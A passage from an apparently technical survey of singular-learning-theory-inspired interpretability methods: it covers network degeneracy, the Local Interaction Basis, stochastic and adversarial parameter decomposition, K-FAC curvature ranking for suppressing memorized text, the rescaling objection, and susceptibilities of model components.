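$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}\,h_j .$$

The Hessian of the behavioral loss is built from averages of products of these derivatives, so it has a flat direction whenever the derivatives of several weights are linearly dependent across the data. Either factor in the derivatives can cause this dependence.

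Linearly dependent activations are the simplest case. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the second is always twice as active as the first, giving activation pairs such as (1, 2) and (3, 6). A neuron in the next layer with incoming weights (3, 1) receives 5 from the first pair and 15 from the second. The weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) give the same results, as does $(3,1)+t\,(2,-1)$ for any $t$. Each neuron in the next layer has one such flat direction in its weights, so a next layer of 100 neurons has 100 flat directions. If we describe the activations by their components along (1, 2) and (2, −1), the second component is always zero and we can delete the weights that multiply it.

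Exact dependence is rare in real networks, but a direction in which the activations vary little has almost the same effect at a finite tolerance. The deleted weights could still matter on unfamiliar inputs. If a new input produced the pair (1, 0), the three sets of weights above would give outputs of 3, 5 and 1. Weight decay favors the smallest weights, (1, 2), which ignore activity along the unused direction.

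Linearly dependent gradients arise when later layers do not depend on some combination of the inputs $p_i$. If the rest of the network uses only $p_1+p_2$, a weight into the first neuron can increase while the corresponding weight into the second decreases by the same amount, without changing the output. This gives one flat direction for every neuron in the earlier layer. Some of these directions are flat only to second order. For example, if the output depends on the square of a quantity that is zero on all the data, the derivative of that square is zero there, but a weight change that makes the quantity nonzero changes the output.

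The other source is synchronized neurons, which are ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs. If neurons $A$ and $B$ are synchronized, we can add a tenth of $B$'s incoming weights to $A$'s and cancel the effect by subtracting a tenth of $A$'s outgoing weights from $B$'s. A group of $s$ synchronized neurons can have up to $s^2$ flat directions, $s$ of which are the rescalings that every ReLU neuron has. If a whole layer is synchronized, it acts as a linear map and adds nothing to the effective parameter count. Attention heads with identical attention patterns allow similar changes, and two such heads of dimension 64 can have 8,192 flat directions beyond those every head has.

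Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard this list as complete. They show that, for dependent activations and synchronized neurons, one can rewrite the network so that each lost parameter corresponds to at least one missing connection. In the numerical example, choosing the weights (5, 0) disconnects the second neuron. They consider this way of rewriting too cumbersome for real networks, where the dependence is only approximate.

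### Modules and degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a heuristic argument that modular networks should be more degenerate. In a network made of two modules with separate inputs and outputs, the behavioral loss is the sum of the two modules' losses, so a free direction in one module stays free however the other module's weights change. When modules interact, moving along a free direction in one can make a direction in the other no longer free, as happens at the origin for the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, where the two lines of minima cross. Other things being equal, a network with separate modules therefore has more freedom in its weights and a lower LLC.

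Real modules would probably exchange some information. If one module passes a few variables to another, the only free directions in it that are sure not to disturb the other are those that leave these variables unchanged. Each variable it passes on therefore acts as a constraint. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of free directions that a connection of strength $v$ removes is proportional to

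$$\log\frac{v}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}},$$

and connections weaker than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ remove none. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the threshold is 0.01. Two connections of strength 0.1 are each ten times the threshold, and together they cost as much as a single connection of strength 1. This suggests a way to find modules: measure all the interactions in a network, then divide it so that the sum of these logarithms over the connections between parts is as small as possible.

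Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. It holds the connections between modules fixed, but letting them vary could add free directions that favor less modular networks. Non-modular low-loss solutions might also be far more common than modular ones. Even if modular networks have lower LLCs, training would favor them only to the extent that it resembles Bayesian learning.

### The Local Interaction Basis

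Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turn the idea into an algorithm. It describes each layer's activations by a new set of features, starting at the last layer and working back:

1. Record the layer's activations over the dataset, subtract their mean, and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for most of their variance.
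2. Drop components with almost no variance and rescale the rest to have a variance of 1.
3. On every data point, compute the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to these rescaled components, and average $J^{\top}J$ over the data to obtain a matrix $M$.
4. Rotate to the eigenvectors of $M$, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply the others by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

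In the last layer, the algorithm only subtracts the mean and rotates to the principal components. In every other layer, the features are

$$\hat h=\Lambda^{1/2}\,V\,D^{-1/2}\,U\,(h-\bar h),$$

where $U$ and $D$ hold the principal components and their variances, and $V$ and $\Lambda$ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $M$. Step 2 removes dependent activations, and step 4 removes directions to which the next layer does not respond. The algorithm does nothing about synchronized neurons. It relies on an approximation that treats activations and gradients as independent and each layer's curvature as separate.

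Interactions between adjacent layers are measured with integrated gradients. The influence of feature $j$ on feature $i$ in the next layer, for an input $x$, is

$$A_{ij}(x)=\hat h_j(x)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigl(\alpha\,\hat h(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ computes the next layer's features from this layer's. The integral scales all the features up from zero to their actual values and accumulates feature $j$'s contribution along the way. The root mean square of $A_{ij}$ over the data gives the strength of the connection. Bushnaq and colleagues then remove connections, weakest first, to see how many the network needs, and run a clustering algorithm on the logarithms of the strengths to look for modules.

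The researchers compared the method with principal components alone. Their first test used five one-layer transformers, trained from different seeds to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks typically solve this task with sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, so they knew roughly what to look for. Across the five networks, 14 of the leading principal components between the attention layer and the next layer seemed to have no effect on later computation, compared with three of the leading features in the new basis. The attention layer needed fewer connections in the new basis in all five networks, but the next layer needed fewer in only three. The new features did not isolate single frequencies more consistently than principal components did, and the clustering separated the frequencies well only in a hand-picked network with a tuned setting.

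The method succeeded most clearly on image classification. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and every layer of all five needed fewer connections in the new basis. In each layer, a single direction accounted for almost all of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles, whereas this ability was spread over several principal components. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct group, accuracy over the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good causal evidence that later layers use the direction to separate the two groups. But the networks had only two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified fewer than half of the images correctly.

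The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four features in a middle layer tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others the researchers examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that didn't explain its moderate responses to other texts. The features were only as interpretable as principal components. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections in the attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the layers of neurons between them) before the loss rose by 0.1, and they found no modules.

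Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models. They suspect the cause is its assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a language model stores features in superposition, no basis has enough directions to give each feature its own. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this particular basis than against the premise that unused directions obscure the network's algorithm.

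Averaging over the whole dataset may also be a problem, because a basis computed from averages cannot make use of degeneracy that occurs only on some inputs. For example, weights that store a rarely needed fact have no effect on nearly all texts, but they are not degenerate on the full dataset because some texts require them.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for directions that are unused on particular inputs. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components and tries to minimize the number needed on any one input. There can be more components than a layer has dimensions, so the method can handle superposition.

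*Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which trains the components on three goals. They must add up to the original weights, a few of them must reproduce the output on each input, and each must be simple, meaning its matrices have low rank. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input, keeps the top $k$, and compares the resulting output with the original. It takes a lot of computation because every component can be as large as the whole network. Its results also depend heavily on $k$, and nobody knows the right value in advance for a real network.

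Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, $U_cV_c^{\top}$, each of which reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Small auxiliary networks predict a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c(x)$ and 1, so an unimportant one can shrink by any amount while one with an importance of 1 stays intact. Apart from an extra term that masks one layer at a time, training minimizes

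$$\Bigl\lVert W-\sum_cU_cV_c^{\top}\Bigr\rVert^2+\beta_1\,D\bigl(f(x\mid W'),f(x\mid W)\bigr)+\beta_2\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p ,\qquad W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^{\top}.$$

The first term keeps the sum close to the original weights, up to a scaling factor. The second penalizes any change $D$ in the output, and the third pushes the importances toward zero.

Both methods were tested on toy networks whose mechanisms are thought to be known. One was the toy model of superposition with five inputs and two hidden dimensions. Its weight matrix has five columns arranged as a pentagon, and each input uses only its own column, so the correct decomposition has five components with one column each. Ordinary matrix factorizations such as the singular value decomposition could find at most two. APD found all five, with nearly perfect directions but lengths about 11% too short. SPD also recovered the lengths to within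 1%. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the middle of the network, SPD used exactly two subcomponents for it, whereas APD failed to find the right mechanisms.

A harder test was a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the output weight matrix into about 100 parts, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all needed on every input and so formed one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right and attribute APD's to a poor choice of $k$. But they had been unsure beforehand which result was correct, so for this matrix the test is less independent than the term "ground truth" suggests.

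*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduces the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random masks may miss a damaging combination of removals, so VPD also searches for the worst one by gradient ascent. The search matters when two subcomponents cancel each other on an input. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so a faithful decomposition should count both as important. VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because one rank-one matrix can combine several unrelated mechanisms.

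Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights, and left out the embeddings. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were active at each position in a text. None of the APD, SPD and VPD papers decomposes a larger network, and the largest model with an LLC estimate is about a hundred times as large as this one.

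| Subcomponents used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through training the original network was when it had the same loss. Keeping only the subcomponents with any importance gives a model no better than the original after 12% of its training. Much of what the network learned later seems to depend on subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant. The decomposition is also vulnerable to the adversarial search. After 20 steps, the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as clearly not robust at that point,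 although they argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

Other results are more encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP layer with sparse features. When each method was trained on its usual objective, VPD reproduced the network's behavior better for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objectives but, unlike the transcoders, VPD did not overfit to its training objective. They also edited subcomponents by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

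The attention subcomponents, including those involved in attending to the previous token, typically span several heads. If attention layers divide computation this way, measuring one head at a time, as with the refined LLC, can split a single mechanism into several pieces.

### How much loss geometry remains

APD and SPD both grew partly out of singular learning theory, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe SPD as approximately measuring degeneracy on different parts of the data. The researcher has to choose the part of the data for the data-refined LLC, whereas SPD identifies the relevant inputs automatically. However, none of the three methods computes an LLC, samples from a posterior or uses a Hessian.

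The link is clearest for a single input. The allowed masks in SPD form a box in weight space with the trained network at one corner, and SPD is trained to keep the output constant throughout the box. If this succeeds, removing an unimportant subcomponent moves the weights along a direction in which the behavioral loss on that input stays flat until the subcomponent is fully removed.

Many flat directions do not allow such removal. In the two-weight network $a\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $a=2$ and $w=3$, the weights can move along the curve $aw=6$ without changing the output on the input 1, but setting either weight to zero changes that output from 6 to 0. This freedom to rescale the weights lowers the LLC, but SPD does not detect it, which is an advantage for interpretability.

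SPD can also miss informative degeneracy, for example in a majority vote among three copies of a bit. Any two copies would be enough, so the penalty on importance would favor marking two as necessary and the third as unused, although all three have the same role.

VPD moves further from the loss landscape because its masks can differ at each position in a text. When they do, the masked network no longer corresponds to a single setting of the weights, so it is not a point on the landscape. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) stays closer to local geometry. It looks for low-rank weight directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct the gradient of a loss between the network's output and a baseline output. But gradients describe only small changes, and SPD tests removals directly because such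 approximations can be poor.

The LLC might still help define what makes a component simple. APD measures simplicity by matrix rank, so the same mechanism can look more complex when it spans two layers than when it fits in one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* speculates that a version of the weight-refined LLC could avoid this. SPD and VPD instead restrict every subcomponent to rank one within a single matrix, so they need a separate clustering step to recover mechanisms that span several layers.

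## Ranking weight directions by curvature

Second-order methods use the loss landscape more directly than parameter decomposition does. Researchers approximate the Hessian of a trained network, rank weight directions by how sharply the loss curves along them, and test which behaviors depend on each part of the ranking. They don't have to train a decomposition first, so the approach already works on language models with billions of weights.

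### What Hessian spectra look like

The Hessian of a network with $d$ weights has $d^2$ entries, far too many to write out for a large model. Researchers can still multiply it by any vector $v$, by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(w+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(w-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Repeating this multiplication gives the largest eigenvalues and a rough distribution of the rest. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) did this for open language models with up to 100 billion parameters.

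Trained networks typically have a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. In classifiers, the outliers have a fairly clear meaning. Vardan Papyan predicted that a network with $C$ classes should have $C-1$ large eigenvalues, which come from the differences between classes, and a smaller one from the average over all classes. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear outliers instead of the predicted nine. The eight range from 20.5 to 829, while the bulk has a median of 0.013.

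A gap in the spectrum doesn't prove that the network separates different kinds of computation. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives such a gap for deep linear networks. When the nonzero singular values are nearly equal, the largest eigenvalues in a network with $L$ layers are about $L$ times those in the bulk. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) traces the bulk and the outliers to a nearby, more symmetric configuration whose Hessian has many repeated eigenvalues. These split into clusters when the symmetry breaks. Researchers therefore have to test what the directions on each side of the gap do.

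### K-FAC in four steps

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, gives a full set of ranked directions with little computation. It approximates the Fisher matrix, which equals the Hessian when the model's predictions match the data distribution.

Consider one weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering it and $g$ the gradient of the log-probability with respect to its output. On one example, the gradient for $W$ is the outer product $ga^{\top}$. The exact Fisher matrix for $W$ averages products of these gradients, and K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

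$$F_W=\mathbb{E}\left[gg^{\top}\otimes aa^{\top}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}\left[gg^{\top}\right]\otimes\mathbb{E}\left[aa^{\top}\right]=G\otimes A .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run text through the model and average $aa^{\top}$ to get $A$.
2. At each position, sample a token from the model's own prediction, compute the gradient of its log-probability, and average $gg^{\top}$ to get $G$.
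3. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$, and the eigenvectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $\mu_j$ of $A$.
4. Pair them up. Each pair gives a weight direction $u_iv_j^{\top}$ with approximate curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

For a 4,000 × 10,000 matrix, $F_W$ has $1.6\times10^{15}$ entries, but $G$ and $A$ have only 116 million between them.

*AI Engram* (2026) states the two assumptions behind this saving: that layers are independent of each other, and that activations are independent of output gradients. The Local Interaction Basis relied on the same assumptions. The second assumption fails when, for example, $a=1$ and $g=0$ on half the inputs, and $a=0$ and $g=1$ on the other half. The weight then has no first-order effect for any input, so its true Fisher curvature is 0, but K-FAC gives ½ × ½ = ¼.

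The first assumption can also fail badly. Granziol and Juarev found that dropping the interactions between blocks of the Hessian can cause errors about as large as the quantity being estimated, even in mid-sized language models. This matters more for calculations over the whole network than for ranking directions within one matrix.

### Why memorized text looks flat

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used K-FAC to look for the weights that language models use to recite training text. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because small changes are enough to break an exact match.

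Averaging curvature over many examples reverses the order. Suppose a direction in a shared mechanism has curvature 1 on all 10,000 examples in a dataset, so its average is also 1. A direction used only to recite one passage might have curvature 100 on that passage and 0 on everything else, for an average of 0.01. "Dilution" describes this better than Merullo and colleagues' statement that such individual directions largely cancel in the average, because no example can contribute negative curvature to the Fisher matrix.

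Some of the earlier evidence concerns curvature with respect to a model's inputs instead of its weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in diffusion models, which generate images, input curvature helps show when a model has begun to memorize but does not reflect how often the model copies a particular image. The averaging argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because it requires only that different memorized items rely on different weight directions.

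Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorized and ordinary text activated weight directions of different curvature in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. At the input to one late MLP layer, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text did.

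### Removing the flat directions

To test whether recitation depends on the flat directions, Merullo and colleagues removed them. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum over the K-FAC directions,

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j .$$

They kept the directions with the largest $\lambda_i\mu_j$ until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, using statistics from about 20 million tokens. The edit does not require a list of passages to forget, but they used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

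They counted a passage as recited if the model, given 64 tokens of training text, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested recall of the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. They used two methods for comparison. BalancedSubnet uses a set of memorized passages and a set of ordinary ones to learn which individual weights to switch off. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps only the largest components of a weight matrix and uses no data.

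| Edit to the 7B model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so all three edits did some general damage. K-FAC's main advantage over BalancedSubnet was on the quotations, which BalancedSubnet had not trained on.

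The SVD edit did about as well without measuring curvature. The two orderings may overlap, since *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the leading singular directions of pretrained weights align closely with the directions that are sensitive according to the Fisher matrix. The language-model results are therefore weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memorization, although K-FAC did better on quotations in a 1B model (27.7% recited, against 39.6% for SVD).

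Curvature had a clearer advantage in an experiment on image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers on images, 10% of which had random labels. The model reproduced 81.6% of these random labels before editing and 3.5% after either edit. After the K-FAC edit, the model gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD.

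The edits suppress recitation but may not erase what the model memorized. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the K-FAC edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. They also expect memorized text to resurface with further training. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) corrects activations only at positions where a signal suggests verbatim recall, whereas a change to the weights affects every position.

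### Arithmetic, facts and reasoning

The K-FAC edit also affected abilities that have little to do with reciting passages.

| Task | Unedited | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 27.2% | 11.6% |
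| Counting objects | 62.4% | 45.6% | 39.6% |

On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and reached the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rarer kinds of facts. It fell by 78% relative to the original model for the names of companies' chief executives, but changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country's largest city.

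Merullo and colleagues arrange these abilities on a spectrum from memorization to reasoning. A more cautious interpretation is that the ranking reflects how much a direction matters on average over the text used to compute it, so a rarely needed mechanism can rank low even if it computes something precise and general. Merullo and colleagues say they don't know whether the model memorized its arithmetic or uses specialized mechanisms for it. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from their employer, Goodfire, says the edit can be heavy-handed.

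Edits that ignore curvature can also damage factual recall. *Beyond Variance* (2026) reports that plain SVD compression does this while preserving the model's handling of syntax.

Evidence from fine-tuning supports the idea that widely used abilities depend on the most curved directions. If they do, changes along those directions should cause more forgetting. *MixSD* (2026) reports this relationship in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 respectively. To protect existing abilities, *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine new edits to flat directions. The results for arithmetic and rare facts suggest that such edits could still do damage that would barely show in an average over general text.

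### Exact curvature in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on networks small enough that they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix instead of using K-FAC, though they still ignored interactions between layers. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing.

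When the researchers kept only the 45 or so most curved directions of the first layer, the network reached nearly its best accuracy on real photographs but recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cutoff could preserve accuracy on photographs without also preserving it on noise.

When Bernstein and colleagues instead gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels, the separation for the network as a whole was clear when they computed the Fisher matrix using only correctly labeled photographs. It broke down when they used a sample of all the training data. Getting the cleaner separation therefore requires knowing which labels are wrong.

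This experiment also only partly supports the averaging argument. As the argument predicts, when the training data included noise images, real photographs contributed most to the highly curved directions of the first layer and noise images contributed most to the flat ones. But when some photographs had wrong labels, the correctly and incorrectly labeled ones contributed in the same ratio at every level of curvature. Keeping the most curved directions still favored the true labels in some layers, so averaging can't be the full explanation.

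Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect in small transformers that learned linear regression in context. These models first learned to handle new regression tasks, then overfitted to the tasks in their training set. Removing flat directions from the MLP in the second block recovered about half of the performance on new tasks that the models had lost since their peak. The same edit to the attention layer in that block only made the models worse.

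A linear model shows why removal can help, and why it can go too far. Each of $n$ training examples has $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, which are random numbers unrelated to the correct answer. If some labels are wrong, the fitted model uses the barcodes to explain the errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected error on new data by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

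where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With 200 examples, 10 informative features and 50 barcodes, the reduction is 36% of that variance. But in practice the researcher sees only directions ranked by variance. In this example, an informative feature with a variance below about 1.5 blends into the barcode directions, and removing the low-ranked directions then discards useful information too.

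### The rescaling objection

As the two-weight network showed, rescaling changes a network's curvature without changing its function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised this as an objection to explaining generalization by flat minima, but it is just as relevant to ranking weight directions by curvature.

To see the effect on a ranking, fit the same kind of network, with output $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, to $y=x$ on positive inputs whose mean square is 1. If the loss is half the mean squared error, every minimum with positive $w_1$ has $w_1w_2=1$ and the Hessian

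$$H=\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The two settings below compute exactly the same function.

| Measure | $w_1=1,\ w_2=1$ | $w_1=10,\ w_2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Curvature along $w_1$ alone | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along $w_2$ alone | 1 | 100 |
| Number of nonzero eigenvalues | 1 | 1 |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/2 |
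| Loss after setting $w_1$ to zero | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At the first setting, the two weights rank equally. At the second, $w_2$ ranks far above $w_1$, although the computation is the same. Dinh and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Measuring the total volume of low-loss weights doesn't help, because the low-loss region extends infinitely along curves such as $w_1w_2=1$ and has infinite volume.

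More generally, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates with Jacobian $J$ turns the Hessian at a minimum into $J^{\top}HJ$. The number of zero eigenvalues, the LLC and the difference between two networks' outputs stay the same. The largest eigenvalue, the trace and the ranking of directions by curvature can change, so they have meaning only for a fixed choice of coordinates.

K-FAC rankings belong to this second group. In OLMo-2, we could multiply one row of an MLP's "up" matrix by 10 and divide the matching column of its "down" matrix by 10 without changing the output. The gradients arriving at that row would shrink tenfold, so its K-FAC curvature would fall by a factor of 100. The edit might then remove weights it would otherwise have kept.

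Multiplying each direction's curvature by its squared coefficient, $C_{ij}^2$, would reduce the problem. In the two-weight network, half the product of $w_1^2$ and the curvature along $w_1$ is 1/2 at both settings, which is exactly the loss from removing that weight. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce Merullo and colleagues' edit on the 1B model, proposes this formula but lists expected results instead of measurements. The ranking would still depend somewhat on the coordinates, because rescaling also changes the eigenvectors.

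The best reply to Dinh and colleagues is that training favors some equivalent settings over others. In this network, weight decay favors the setting where both weights are 1. Networks trained in the same way may therefore have comparable curvatures, even though the function itself doesn't determine them. In Merullo and colleagues' vision transformers, stronger weight decay generally sharpened the separation between bands. This fits the reply but doesn't prove it, since weight decay also affects what a network learns.

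Even with fixed coordinates, flatness does not always explain why a network generalizes. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that, for two-layer ReLU networks, flatness provably implies generalization in some settings, but in others some of the flattest solutions generalize badly.

### Bands are not mechanisms

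Curvature ranking can separate broad kinds of computation, such as those needed for most text from those needed for only a few passages, but it doesn't describe an algorithm. If two unrelated mechanisms have the same average curvature, any rotation of their two directions is an equally valid pair of eigenvectors, so the ranking can't identify the pair that matches the mechanisms. It also doesn't show the order in which the parts of a band operate or what information passes between them.

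In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested whether curvature can group parts into mechanisms. He took the subcomponents that SPD and VPD had found in 20 small networks with known mechanisms, and grouped them by several similarity measures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the known mechanisms and 0 is chance, similarity based on the Fisher matrix of the outputs scored −0.01 and K-FAC scored 0.25. Grouping subcomponents that were important on the same inputs scored 0.99.

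The same simple measure also beat K-FAC on the 67-million-weight language model that VPD had decomposed. Curvature did better on an artificial benchmark where shared importance carried no information, scoring 0.36 with the Fisher matrix and 0.31 with K-FAC. Curvature may therefore help when other signals fail, but it ranked directions poorly in the networks where researchers had a working alternative.

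Curvature at one point also misses the wider shape of the landscape. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) measured how deep and separate the basins were in a two-dimensional slice of a language model's loss during training. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of one run, this measure fell as the landscape became smoother, while the trace of the Hessian rose. Even close to the trained weights, the Hessian can miss structure that other probes detect, as it does in small networks trained to imitate automata.

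## Measuring how parts of a network respond to shifts in the data

Mayner's comparison suggests that the inputs a part is needed for are a better guide to its mechanism than its curvature. Susceptibilities bring those inputs into the geometric measurement. Researchers calculate how the cloud of low-loss weights around the trained network would change in one component, such as an attention head, if the training data shifted slightly, for example to include a little more computer code. Heads that respond similarly to many shifts may belong to the same circuit. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for language models. The idea comes from physics, where researchers learn about a material's interior from its response to a weak magnetic field.

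### A derivative that needs no retraining

Let $q$ be the training distribution and $q'$ another distribution, for example one that contains only code. A mixture with a fraction $h$ of $q'$ has the loss

$$L^h(w)=L(w)+h\,\Delta L(w),\qquad \Delta L=L'-L,$$

where $L'$ is the loss on $q'$. Putting $L^h$ in place of $L$ in the local posterior gives a slightly different cloud of weights for each $h$. An observable $\phi(w)$ is any function of the weights, and $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ is its average over that cloud. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes at the start of the shift, divided by $n\beta$:

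$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

To calculate it, we write the shifted average using only averages over the original cloud:

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h=\frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle_0}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle_0}.$$

At $h=0$ the numerator is $\langle\phi\rangle$ and its derivative is $-n\beta\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$. The denominator is 1 and its derivative is $-n\beta\langle\Delta L\rangle$. The quotient rule then gives

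$$\chi=-\bigl(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\bigr)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

Physicists call this kind of result a fluctuation–dissipation theorem. The covariance involves only the original cloud, so researchers can draw one set of samples around the trained network and use it to calculate the response to any number of shifts, without retraining. The answer holds for very small shifts, and it describes how the Bayesian posterior would respond, which may differ from what gradient descent would do on the shifted data.

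### One token and one component

To study a component $C$, Baker and colleagues freeze all the other weights and use the excess loss as the observable:

$$\phi_C(v)=L(u^*,v)-L(u^*,v^*),$$

where $v$ is the component's weights and $u^*$ is the rest. The average of $\phi_C$ times $n\beta$ is the usual estimate of the component's weight-refined LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that estimate changes as the data shift.

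The smallest possible shift gives a little more weight to a single token $y$ in a context $x$. If $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\bigr).$$

Averaging the per-token susceptibility over a dataset should give the susceptibility to the whole dataset. Baker and colleagues compared these averages with direct estimates for every head and dataset and found a correlation of 0.958.

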